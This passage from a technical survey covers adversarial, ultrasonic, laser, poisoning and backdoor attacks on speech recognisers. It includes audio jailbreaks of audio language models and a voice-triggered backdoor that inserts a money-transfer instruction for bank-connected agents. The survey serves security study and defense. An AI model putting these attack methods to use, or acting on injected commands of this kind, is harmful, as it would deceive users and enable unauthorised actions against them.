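GATAS shows that an attacker can get natural-sounding errors without access to a model's parameters if they supply the whole recording and can query the model freely. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested only the smallest Whisper model and one synthetic voice, and they didn't check whether the clips also fooled other recognisers.

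### Building the attack on another model

An attacker who can't make thousands of queries can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen et al., 2020) used about 1,500 queries to train a local imitation of the target. Examples made on the imitation alone rarely transferred, so the attack combined the imitation with a large open recogniser. Its success rate on files sent to the target was about 60%.

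Fang and colleagues developed ZQ-Attack, a targeted attack that needs no queries to the target recogniser. It uses several open recognisers of different designs as surrogates, so that the perturbation can't depend on the quirks of one. It starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command at the lowest volume at which every surrogate still transcribes it. It then adjusts this audio on one surrogate after another, in shuffled order, using information from the earlier ones at each step.

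ZQ-Attack succeeded every time on four online transcription services, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB, and on 16 open recognisers, at 19.7 dB. It probably works in large part because it starts with a real spoken command under the audio, and any good recogniser has learned to pick out speech. Most gradient attacks instead start from silence or random noise and find whatever pattern one network responds to.

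### Exploiting the steps before the network

The third approach exploits the fixed processing that turns sound into features, rather than the network itself. People can follow speech with many of its frequencies missing. The Kenansville attack removes frequency components from a recording so that the features change enough to make the transcript wrong, but a person can still understand the speech.

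Abdullah and colleagues report that the Kenansville attack takes 15 queries and a few seconds per recording, and that it worked on six systems and over telephone lines. They write that signal-processing attacks can guarantee success on any recording, but for an untargeted attack, success means any change in the transcript. Kenansville alters a recording by removing parts of the audio, and Wilbrand Peña and colleagues describe a trade-off between its effectiveness and sound quality.

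Signal-processing attacks transfer well because many recognisers compute similar features. As of 2020, none let the attacker choose the new transcript while keeping the audio clean. Kenansville doesn't let the attacker choose the transcript, and the attacks that allow this produce audio that people hear as noise.

### The 2020 transfer experiments

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have made it easy. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed that sets the starting parameters. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, using 11 target phrases such as "open the door".

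This produced 17,243 examples, some quiet and some loud, that worked on the copy they were made for. None produced its target on any other copy, and the target was not among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. The result was the same for copies trained from the same seed, and for nearly 240,000 examples made with PGD. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so that even identically configured copies end up with different decision boundaries.

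Examples transferred only when the target was almost the same as the correct text. When the target was a copy's second most likely transcript, 6.5% of the quiet examples and 40% of the loud ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, the figures fell to 3% and 31%.

All these figures are for targeted attacks, so an example made for "open the door" counted as a failure if another copy transcribed it as nonsense, even though that would have satisfied an untargeted attacker. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that quiet, targeted attacks on DeepSpeech didn't transfer, but they provide almost no evidence about untargeted attacks.

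### Why whole sentences rarely transfer

Variation in GPU calculations can't fully explain the limited transfer, because image classifiers are trained on the same hardware and attacks transfer easily between them. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for causes in the design of recognisers. Changing parts of the full DeepSpeech model left transfer at zero, so they built a tiny recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, trained five copies, and changed one thing at a time.

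| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned features instead of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 60% |
| No recurrent layer (the part that carries information from frame to frame) | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a symbol per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

The last row alone may explain much of the failure. If each digit had a 42% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all four would transfer $0.42^4 \approx 3\%$ of the time, close to the 4% observed. At 42% per word, a ten-word command would almost never transfer whole. An untargeted attack is more likely to succeed on longer utterances, since it needs only one wrong word.

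The percentages themselves are weak evidence about real recognisers, because the model had about 250,000 parameters and the attack had no separate limit on the size of the perturbation.

Chen and colleagues put more of the blame on the attack. They thought the 2020 examples contained only weak traces of the target phrase, fitted too closely to one model. They also found that the search often made words unnaturally short or long. For example, it could fit "weather" into a stretch of audio far too short for anyone to say it, so another recogniser would be unlikely to detect the word there.

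They made the examples more robust by adding random noise during the search and confining the perturbation to the main frequencies of speech. Five of their ten commands, hidden in clips of a song, transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's speech service. The SNR was about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation had 6% to 41% of the music's energy.

Their success rates need careful interpretation. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 examples worked on Microsoft's service, but all 92 were snapshots of a single search, saved every ten steps, rather than separate attacks. An example also counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the service's five most likely transcripts, a much easier test than the exact match required in 2020.

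The same 92 examples never worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech, which supports their explanation. If the attack had exploited a weakness specific to DeepSpeech, those versions should have been easier to fool than Microsoft's service. More likely, the perturbation had come to resemble someone saying "turn off the light", which the better recogniser transcribed and a person might also hear.

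### Recognisers that learned from unlabelled speech

The clearest exception to the 2020 result comes from *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), which studied recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Developers first train these recognisers to predict hidden parts of recordings that have no transcripts, which is called self-supervised pretraining. They then train them on a smaller set of transcribed speech.

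They computed 85 targeted examples on two of these models together and tried them on 12 others, at an SNR of 30 dB. The targeted column below is 100% minus the WER measured against the attacker's text, so a transcript that partly matches that text can still raise the score. The untargeted column is the WER against the true text, capped at 100%.

| Recognisers the attack had not seen | Targeted | Untargeted |
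|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on similar audiobook recordings | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or more varied speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The two kinds of transfer differ widely in the bottom row, where the same 85 files made recognisers get most of the transcript wrong but almost never made them produce the attacker's words. Even the 6–8% may be partly chance, since any two English sentences may share a word such as "the" or "and".

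Olivier and colleagues trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without the pretraining step to test whether pretraining makes targeted attacks transfer between models. Attacks made on well-trained pretrained versions had a character-level targeted success rate of 25–46% on other pretrained versions and 4–8% on versions trained from scratch. The attacks transferred only if dropout was kept on during the search for a perturbation. Dropout switches off random parts of the surrogate model at each step, which stops the perturbation from relying on any one of them.

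Olivier and colleagues hypothesise that a recogniser trained only to transcribe needs just a small selection of the cues in speech, so two such models may rely on different ones. A model trained to predict missing audio would need nearly all of them, so two of these models would share more cues that an attack can exploit. They didn't measure this overlap, but the hypothesis fits the results for live speech, where perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 did some harm to HuBERT and almost none to Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech.

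Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, applied a similar idea to targets outside this family. They attacked DeepSpeech 2 while also making the altered recording resemble a recording of the target sentence in the lower layers of WavLM, a self-supervised model. They found that matching these layers, which represent basic properties of sound, helped transfer more than matching the higher layers did.

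Adding the extra goal to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised its success rate from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's commercial service, from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's, and from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper large-v3. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed at 8.8 dB, so louder noise can't explain the improvement.

The search had a target sentence, but these results are untargeted because Jin and colleagues counted a success whenever more than half of the characters were wrong. Their figures don't show how often the target sentence appeared. The audio was also poor. At 8.8 dB, the perturbation has about an eighth of the energy of the speech, and software that estimates sound quality rated the clips 1.7 out of 5. A quieter base attack, at 13 dB with the extra goal, succeeded on 27.5% of clips on Alibaba's service and 41% on iFlytek's. Liao and colleagues' June 2026 vocoder attack also transfers to recognisers of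 other designs.

### What to expect from a commercial service

An attacker who only wants to spoil a transcript has a fair chance against a service they have never queried, if listeners will tolerate obvious noise. Making the service transcribe a chosen sentence is harder. ZQ-Attack's perfect success rate is the best evidence that it is possible, but other zero-query methods did much worse. Fang and colleagues report a success rate of about 30% for TransAudio, which changes individual words.

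| Service | Published | Aim | Result | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online speech services, sent files (*Devil's Whisper*) | 2020 | Targeted | about 60% | not comparable |
| Microsoft speech service (Chen and colleagues) | 2021 | Targeted | 5 of 10 commands | 4–12 dB |
| Google speech service (Chen and colleagues) | 2021 | Targeted | 2 commands | not comparable |
| Four online services (Fang and colleagues) | 2024 | Targeted | 100% | 22 dB |
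| Alibaba (Jin and colleagues) | 2025 | Untargeted | 28–41% | 8–13 dB |
| iFlytek (Jin and colleagues) | 2025 | Untargeted | 41–65% | 8–13 dB |

The newest of these tests dates from March 2025, and the individual results for Google and Microsoft are about five years old. A provider can replace its model at any time without notice, so the systems in the older rows may no longer exist. Newer models make fewer ordinary errors, but they may still be vulnerable to transferred attacks. Self-supervised pretraining, for example, made recognisers both more accurate and easier to attack.

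An attacker would benefit most from knowing which open model, if any, a service started from. An early attack developed on Kaldi also worked on iFlytek, and Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek was running a modified version of the same Kaldi model. Olivier and colleagues also found that attacks transferred between three recognisers that shared one pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model but were trained on different amounts of transcribed speech. Attacks developed on one had a targeted success rate of 43–81% on the others, counted by characters. Attacks developed on a public model may therefore work on services built from it, even if the attacker cannot inspect those services.

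## Attacks through the air and through the microphone

Unlike an online transcription service, which accepts audio files, a voice assistant in a hallway takes input only through its microphone. An attacker has to play a sound in the house or find another way to make the microphone produce a signal.

### What a room does to a perturbation

The loudspeaker changes the sound first. It reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others and adds electronic noise. The room then weakens the sound and adds echoes and background noise, as it does with speech, and the microphone adds random noise of its own, as Chen and colleagues note. If the attacker plays $x+\delta$, the recogniser receives roughly

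$$y = h * (x + \delta) + n$$

where $n$ is the noise and $h$ is the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. In a room, that is one click followed by a tail of weaker ones. The star stands for convolution. Every sample of the sound sets off its own copy of $h$, and the copies add up.

A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at the usual 16 kHz sampling rate. The delayed copy reinforces the direct sound at some frequencies and partly cancels it at others. Which frequencies it cancels depends on the positions of the loudspeaker, the microphone and the reflecting surfaces. A sound wave at 4,000 Hz is about 8.5 cm long, so a 4 cm change in the difference between the two paths is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. Moving a phone across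 a table therefore changes the impulse response $h$.

Recognisers can still transcribe speech played through the air because its cues are spread over many frequencies and because they train on recordings made in real rooms. A perturbation computed for an audio file is much easier to disrupt. The attack makes it as quiet as possible, so the target transcript often scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, and a small change to the sound can make the recogniser choose a different one.

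### Optimising over many rooms

The remedy is to put the room into the search. The attacker minimises the average loss over many possible rooms and noises:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,n}\Big[L\big(h*(x+\delta)+n,\; t\big)\Big]$$

This method averages over rooms in the same way that the method for universal perturbations averages over recordings. A simulator calculates $h$ from the size of a room, how much its walls absorb, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. At each step the attacker draws several rooms, convolves the sound with each room's $h$, and averages the gradients. Convolution uses only multiplication and addition, so the gradient is easy to compute through it. Averaging tends to remove any pattern that depends on one arrangement of echoes, and the perturbation that remains is usually louder.

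Qin and colleagues' masked examples failed even in simulated rooms, but they used this method to make a more robust set that worked there. But a simulation is a weaker test than a real room because it omits anything the simulator does not model, such as distortion in a cheap loudspeaker.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already used a simpler method to hide commands in songs and attack the Kaldi toolkit, and had tested it with real loudspeakers. In their experience, loudspeaker noise and microphone distortion did more damage in an ordinary home or office than background noise did. They first measured this damage by playing songs in a quiet room, recording them and subtracting the originals. Because the result depended on the particular devices, they instead added random noise to the song during the search. In the formula above, this keeps $n$ and leaves out $h$, so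 the search ignores echoes.

For the test, they placed loudspeakers 1.5 metres from an iPhone in a large meeting room and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi.

| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment command | Phone call command |
|---|---|---|
| Portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| Laptop | 82% | 60% |
| Broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

These percentages probably measure the share of words recognized correctly, not the share of complete commands. The paper defines its success rate for files as the share of the command's words that Kaldi got right, and gives no other definition for the test through the air. The phone call command has twelve words, nine of them digits, so a transcription with 60% of the words right would not dial the intended number. Even at 96%, Kaldi would get all twelve words right only about 61% of the time if errors were independent.

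The perturbation also had to be much louder to work through the air. The file versions had an SNR of 14 to 18.6 dB, while the versions for the air were below 2 dB, which means the perturbation had about 70% as much energy as the song. Yuan and colleagues call this "slightly bigger", but in their survey of 204 people, an average of 65% heard something abnormal in the songs made for the air, compared with 15% to 28% for the file versions, depending on the type of music. Nobody made out a word of any command, and 40% blamed the loudspeaker or thought the noise sounded like radio. The songs still count as adversarial by the definition used here, because people heard noise and had an innocent explanation for it.

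Some of the songs also worked on iFLYTEK's voice-input app, whose recogniser the attackers could not inspect. When a loudspeaker played the songs, the app, running on several phones, transcribed "open the door" and "good night" perfectly, but never "airplane mode on". The attack also worked through a simulated radio broadcast and through a clip uploaded to YouTube, played from a desktop speaker up to half a metre from the phone. Yuan and colleagues reported the attack to iFLYTEK and were awaiting a reply when they published.

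### Commands that sound like noise

An attacker who doesn't mind making an audible noise doesn't need gradients. The attack in the 2016 paper *Hidden Voice Commands*, by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, first calculated the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of a spoken command. As Chen and colleagues recount, it then converted these features back into sound and added noise. Google's speech service and its phone assistant could still recognise the command, but people could not understand it.

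The black-box version needed no access to the model, but Yuan and colleagues note that it took a lot of human effort because people had to supply the feedback. A white-box version used gradients to attack an older type of acoustic model that neural networks have since replaced.

A hidden command has most of the features of real speech, so it should withstand playback in a room better than a perturbation that only just changes the transcript.

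### Ultrasound

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang et al., 2017) demonstrated the ultrasonic attack, in which the target's microphone shifts an inaudible command back to speech frequencies.

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure. A real one, together with its amplifier, also produces a small term proportional to the square:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2$$

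The attacker takes a recorded command $m(t)$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, with frequency $f_c$:

$$s_{\text{in}} = \big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

This is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio. If the carrier is at 30,000 Hz and the command contains frequencies up to 6,000 Hz, the transmitted sound lies between 24,000 and 36,000 Hz, and nobody hears it. The linear term $A\,s_{\text{in}}$ stays in that range. Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12(1+\cos 2\theta)$, the squared term becomes

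$$B\,s_{\text{in}}^2 = B\Big(\tfrac12 + m(t) + \tfrac12 m(t)^2\Big) + \tfrac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The last part lies around 60,000 Hz. Before digitizing the signal, devices apply a low-pass filter that removes high frequencies, including this part and the linear term. The constant ½ carries no sound. The remaining terms are the command, $m(t)$, and some distortion from $m(t)^2$. The filter can't remove the command because it is already at ordinary speech frequencies.

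For a pure tone at 400 Hz, the distortion adds a second tone at 800 Hz, a quarter as strong. Real circuits distort more than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that at some carrier frequencies on one tablet, the overtones became stronger than the tone itself and speech recognition failed.

They tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems with a laboratory ultrasonic loudspeaker. For some of the devices, the table gives the greatest distance at which each recognised a full command.

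| Device | Distance |
|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | never (the wake phrase worked at 2 cm) |

All three iPhones in the table ran Siri on different versions of Apple's software, and their results ranged from complete failure to success at nearly two metres. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the microphones, amplifiers and filters. Noise in the room also made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. A portable version of the attack, built from a phone, a small amplifier and an ultrasonic transducer, had a range of only 27 cm.

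Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, did somewhat better, with 100% success on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Increasing the power helps only to a point, because the attacker's loudspeaker is also nonlinear and, at high enough volume, makes the command audible itself. In 2018, Roy and colleagues reduced this leakage by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers, which extended the range to about 7.6 metres in open space before audible leakage again set the limit (described in Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, *Light Commands*, 2020). *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that several uncoordinated ultrasonic sources can also combine into audible by-products, which could expose an attacker.

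### The victim's own loudspeaker

These attacks need special equipment near the target. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) instead used loudspeakers the victim already owns. Ordinary loudspeakers can play sounds up to about 22,000 Hz, and most people hear very little above 16,000 Hz, which leaves a band about 6,000 Hz wide for the attack.

Ordinary amplitude modulation doesn't fit into it. The modulated command appears twice, once on each side of the carrier, so a command 6,000 Hz wide takes up 12,000 Hz. The two halves are mirror images, however, and NUIT transmits only one. Squaring this signal and keeping the low frequencies gives

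$$\tfrac12 + v(t) + \tfrac12\big(v(t)^2 + \hat v(t)^2\big)$$

where $v$ is the command and $\hat v$ is a copy with every frequency shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The command comes back as before, with slightly different distortion.

The attacker can put this sound into a video, website or app to attack the device that plays it or another device nearby. When the target is the phone playing the sound, the command has to be short and fast, because voice assistants mute or turn down the phone's loudspeaker once they detect the wake phrase. The shortest delay Xia and colleagues measured before this happened was 0.77 seconds.

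Of 17 devices, 10 were vulnerable to their own loudspeaker and 16 to another device's, the exception again being the iPhone 6 Plus. The distance at which at least 80% of attempts worked depended heavily on the loudspeaker and the target. It was 4.6 metres from a Samsung television to one LG phone, but only 35 cm from the television to an iPhone XR and 3 cm from one iPhone XR to another. Noise interfered here too, and at 70 dB, about the level of a café, the success rate for a command from another device 25 cm away fell to 40%.

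File compression offers some accidental protection. MP3 discards much of the sound above 16,000 Hz, and attacks on Siri failed when the audio was in that format. Attacks on the other assistants still worked, apparently because their wake phrases need a narrower range of frequencies. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people may hear the sound.

### Light

Sugawara and colleagues used a laser instead of sound. They varied the beam's brightness to match the waveform of a recorded command and aimed it at the small hole that lets sound into a microphone. The microphone produced the same electrical signal as if someone had spoken.

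To find out why, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. The strongest response came from the chip that turns the diaphragm's movements into a voltage. Light that strikes a semiconductor drives a small current through it, and the circuit processes this current in the same way as the diaphragm's signal. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, it stopped responding. But the microphone still produced a signal when they aimed the light at the diaphragm, so there must be a second effect. They suspect that the light makes the diaphragm vibrate.

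All 17 smart speakers, phones and other devices tested accepted commands sent by laser. Each device had to recognise four different commands, three times in a row each, except that Facebook's assistant was excused from one command because it kept missing the word "laser". Some smart speakers needed less than 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, while phones and tablets needed 21 to 60. At 5 milliwatts, two smart speakers still responded at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. At 60 milliwatts, the attack worked on the two Android phones only up to 5 metres.

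In a more realistic test, Sugawara and colleagues aimed a 5-milliwatt laser beam from a bell tower at a Google Home on a windowsill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window even though wind shook the beam. Distance alone is therefore little protection, but the attacker needs careful aim and a clear line of sight, which a curtain blocks. The owner may also notice a spot of light or hear the device reply. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, but for safety reasons the researchers tested one only at 30 cm.

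The Light Commands researchers informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and several other companies before publishing their findings in November 2019. Amazon and Google said they were reviewing the research, according to Voicebot's *Laser Security* (2019). Apple declined to comment, according to Android Central's *Hackers can control your Google Home or Amazon Echo*. The Light Commands website reports no sign of malicious use. Schneier's *Manipulating Systems Using Remote Lasers* describes follow-up work on a newer Amazon Echo and on sensors in medical devices and autonomous vehicles.

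### Which part failed?

Playing the microphone's output to a person and asking what they hear distinguishes these attacks. With *CommanderSong*, the person hears a noisy song, while the recogniser transcribes a command. With a hidden voice command, the person hears a rasp. In both cases the microphone has worked correctly, but the recogniser's transcript differs from what people hear. Training a better recogniser could fix that.

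A person listening to the microphone's recording of an ultrasound or laser attack would most likely hear "unlock the front door", perhaps a little distorted, and would agree with the transcript. The WER is zero when measured against this recording, but if nobody spoke in the hallway, the WER measured against what people said there is undefined, because the number of reference words, $N$, is zero.

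Better recognition may make such attacks easier. Facebook's Portal Mini has two voice assistants that share a microphone. Amazon's responded to the laser at 1 milliwatt, while Facebook's required 6 milliwatts. Sugawara and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two recognisers. Evidence from one device is weak, but it makes sense that a recogniser that is better at handling faint or distorted speech would also be better at recognising faint or distorted injected commands.

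The recogniser also affects how far the attack reaches, although the hardware determines whether there is anything to recognise. *DolphinAttack* found a similar difference on one iPhone, where the attack reached 30 cm against Siri and 16 cm against Google's voice search.

A recogniser might learn to detect the distortion in an injected command and refuse it. Zhang and colleagues found differences between 500 and 1,000 Hz and trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", which then correctly sorted 14 others into played and injected ones. The test was very small and used only one phrase and synthetic voices. More importantly, the classifier identifies where a sound came from rather than which words it contains, so a recogniser that transcribes speech very well could still be useless at detecting injected commands.

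The best evidence of a NUIT attack is the original sound above 16,000 Hz, which the microphone picks up along with the command that sound creates. Xia and colleagues square the high-frequency part of the recording and check whether the result matches the speech. In a simulation with 300 recordings, this separated attacks from real speech without error. The device has to run the check before it reduces the audio to 16,000 samples a second, the rate most recognisers use, because audio at that rate contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

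Surveys make a similar distinction. *Security and privacy problems in voice assistant applications* (Li, Chen et al., 2023) separates machine-learning attacks on software from frequency modulation that exploits hardware. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists sensor attacks separately from adversarial ones but discusses both under each sense, such as sight or hearing. This is also reasonable, since a robot has to withstand both.

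### Changing the hardware

One defense against ultrasonic attacks is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound, and the iPhone 6 Plus comes close to having one. Xia and colleagues played an 18,000 Hz tone at increasing levels to an iPhone 6 Plus and an iPhone X. The iPhone X's response became nonlinear at 73 dB, while the iPhone 6 Plus stayed linear up to 115 dB. They attribute this to the iPhone 6 Plus's low-gain amplifier, which keeps the signal well below the level at which the circuit starts to distort.

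The same amplifier makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. When Xia and colleagues played a soft spoken command from 20 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus never recognised it, while the iPhone X recognised it every time, even at 50 cm. They suggest that this is why Apple went back to higher gain in later models. If so, the change improved recognition of quiet speech but also made the phones more vulnerable to attack.

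Zhang and colleagues propose a circuit that avoids this trade-off. It would sit before the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present. It would detect a modulated carrier, recover the command it carries, and subtract that command from the signal. Ordinary speech should pass through unaffected because it is unrelated to any ultrasound in the room.

A manufacturer can block laser attacks by putting an opaque barrier inside the microphone, so that sound bends around it but light can't reach the diaphragm or the chip. The barrier has to block infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. The epoxy test showed that covering only the chip isn't enough. Thin fabric isn't enough either, since the cloth-covered Google Home Mini still responded to laser commands at 20 metres.

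Comparing the signals from a device's microphones may help protect devices that people already own, because manufacturers could add the check in software. Most smart speakers have several microphones, and a voice in the room reaches all of them, while a narrow laser beam reaches only one. Every device that Sugawara and colleagues tested had more than one microphone, yet accepted commands from a signal at a single microphone. A wide beam might defeat the check, however. The researchers used a modified laser flashlight to light the whole of a Google Home from 10 metres away, and it still accepted commands.

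## Attacks planted during training

The attacks described so far alter the sound or the microphone's signal but leave the recogniser unchanged. An attacker with access to the training data or the model's parameters can change the recogniser itself. An everyday sound, such as a car horn, or a particular person's voice may then be enough to corrupt a transcript.

### General damage and hidden rules

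Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. The crudest kind makes the recogniser worse at everything. Aravindhan G and colleagues added gradient-based perturbations to training audio, and Whisper's WER rose from 5.66% to between 23% and 85%, depending on how loud the perturbations were. A developer would notice damage on this scale in the first accuracy test and go back to an earlier version of the model.

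Attackers can also aim poisoning at chosen recordings. *VenoMave* (2020) did this to a spoken-digit recogniser, with an 86.67% success rate after poisoning an average of 0.17% of the training data. But the attacker has to choose the recordings before training.

A backdoor, or hidden rule, is more flexible because it affects any recording that contains the trigger and no others. The attacker usually adds the trigger to a small share of the training recordings and changes their transcripts, and the model learns to link the trigger to the new transcripts during normal training. Researchers report the success rate (how often the backdoor works when the trigger is present), the false-positive rate (how often it activates without the trigger) and clean WER, which should barely change if the backdoor is to stay hidden.

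### How a backdoor reaches its victim

Most organisations don't train a recogniser from scratch but download a finished model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on their own recordings. *EmoBack* (2024) lists three ways to insert a backdoor: through the training data, the code or the model's parameters. A contractor or a dishonest employee who does the fine-tuning may have access to all three.

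Scraped audio is hard to check because there is so much of it. Whisper's training audio, for example, would take about 78 years to play. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that relying on web scraping and third-party data makes developers more likely to collect poisoned recordings.

The attacker can also publish a useful dataset that has been partly poisoned. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagine a laboratory that downloads recorded commands to adapt Whisper to a voice-controlled robot vehicle. They built such a dataset from seven people reading 100 phrases and poisoned up to 5% of it.

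Downloaded models carry a similar risk. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) tampered with HuBERT without assuming anything about what its users would build. They trained it to produce the same internal representation whenever a siren sounded, regardless of what anyone was saying, and used a second training objective to keep its processing of other audio normal.

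They then fine-tuned the model on ten hours of transcribed speech, as a victim would. Without the siren, its WER was 11.4%, the same as an untampered HuBERT's. Adding the siren raised it to 98.4%, compared with 14.4% for the untampered model. When loudspeakers a metre from the microphone played the speech and the siren, the tampered model's WER was still 81% to 83%, while the untampered model's rose to 25%.

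A backdoor doesn't always survive this kind of reuse. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used typewriter clicks to make a speech language model output a fixed sentence, which worked on 99.2% of recordings. When they kept only the poisoned speech encoder and trained the other components on clean data, the success rate fell to zero. The results probably differ because the attacks had different goals. Yun and colleagues only had to destroy information, which later components can't restore, while producing a chosen sentence requires those components to turn the encoder's signal into particular words.

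### Triggers that someone has to supply

Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used an ultrasonic tone at 21,000 Hz as the trigger. Poisoning less than 1% of the data achieved a success rate of up to 100%, but their models only had to distinguish 10 or 30 single words. The tone also requires audio sampled at 44,100 Hz instead of the usual 16,000 Hz.

Bartolini and colleagues chose sounds that would not stand out in a factory, such as a finger snap, a car horn and a forklift's reversing alarm. Each made Whisper tiny add a command to its transcript, such as "shut down" or "move forward and stop". With 5% of the data poisoned, the triggers worked about 90% of the time alongside speech, and clean WER changed by less than half a percentage point.

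Some triggers change the speech itself. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) altered its speed, accent or emotional tone to make audio language models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Changing the speed or adding background noise worked more than 90% of the time on average, while changing the volume had little effect.

*GhostWord* gives the attacker control over single words. Each trigger is a burst of noise about 0.4 seconds long, paired in training with one target word. Playing the trigger for "allowed" over the spoken word "denied" can make the recogniser write "allowed". The average success rate was 89.3% across four recognisers and two languages. The attacker changes only one word in each poisoned transcript, which avoids the repetition in earlier attacks, where the same suspicious sentence appeared hundreds of times in the training data.

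All these attacks require someone to get the trigger into the audio while the recogniser is in use, by playing a sound, editing a file or altering the speech. *GhostWord* also needs the noise to fall on the right word. A defender can try to remove an added sound. When Bartolini and colleagues used software to discard everything except speech, the finger snap became almost useless, but a car horn after the speech still worked about 60% of the time. The same kind of filter barely affected *GhostWord*, whose noise overlaps the words.

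### A person's voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a particular person speaks, whatever they say. The input is that person's ordinary speech, with no added sound. The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning and some recordings of the target, which are easy to find for a politician or a chief executive.

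A recogniser should output the same words no matter who says them, but its encoder still holds information about the speaker. The attack makes this information more prominent and then uses it.

In the first phase, Krčo and colleagues continued training the recogniser on 28,539 LibriSpeech recordings by 251 readers. They attached a temporary classifier to the encoder, which had to identify the reader, and trained both tasks together:

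$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

They then removed the classifier, so the finished model has the same structure as the original.

The second phase trains the model to produce the attacker's output for one particular voice. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real recordings of her and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program, all with altered transcripts. They mixed these with 1,920 clips of 16 other people and 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings, all with normal transcripts, so that the model would learn to treat only Dench's voice differently. They tested the model on real recordings of her from sessions not used in training.

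Adding the cloned speech to the two minutes of real speech raised the success rate on Whisper-medium from 72.6% to 90.2%. Using six minutes of real speech instead of two, within the same 20-minute total, made almost no difference.

### Three effects on the transcript

The simplest version of the attack replaces everything Dench says with "I am hacked". With Whisper-medium, it worked on 90.2% of her clips and had a false-positive rate of 1.7% on other people's clips. With Parakeet, a CTC recogniser from Nvidia, the rates were 97.0% and 0%.

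The Whisper figure is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so the best and worst runs were at least 25 points apart. Other voices were harder to target, with average success on Whisper-medium ranging from 50% to 68% for the actors Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling. False positives were also more common among similar voices, reaching 10.9% for the speakers closest to Watts.

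The backdoor's success rate for Dench fell only to 81–84% with noise and moderate echo. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies cut the average to 53%, but the rate varied by at least 85 points between runs.

A subtler version of the attack keeps the transcript but adds or removes "not", the kind of error that reversed the doctor's statement about aspirin. It succeeded on 35% of the clips where such a change was possible, with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. This is harder to learn than the fixed phrase because the right output depends on what Dench says and differs from the normal transcript by only a word or two. Skipping the first phase cut the success rate to 12.6%, even with the same total amount of training. For the fixed phrase, skipping it made little difference to the success rate but did more harm to ordinary transcription.

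The third version appends an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium added it to 93.2% of Dench's clips. Krčo and colleagues then passed up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each run to language-model agents with access to a simulated bank.

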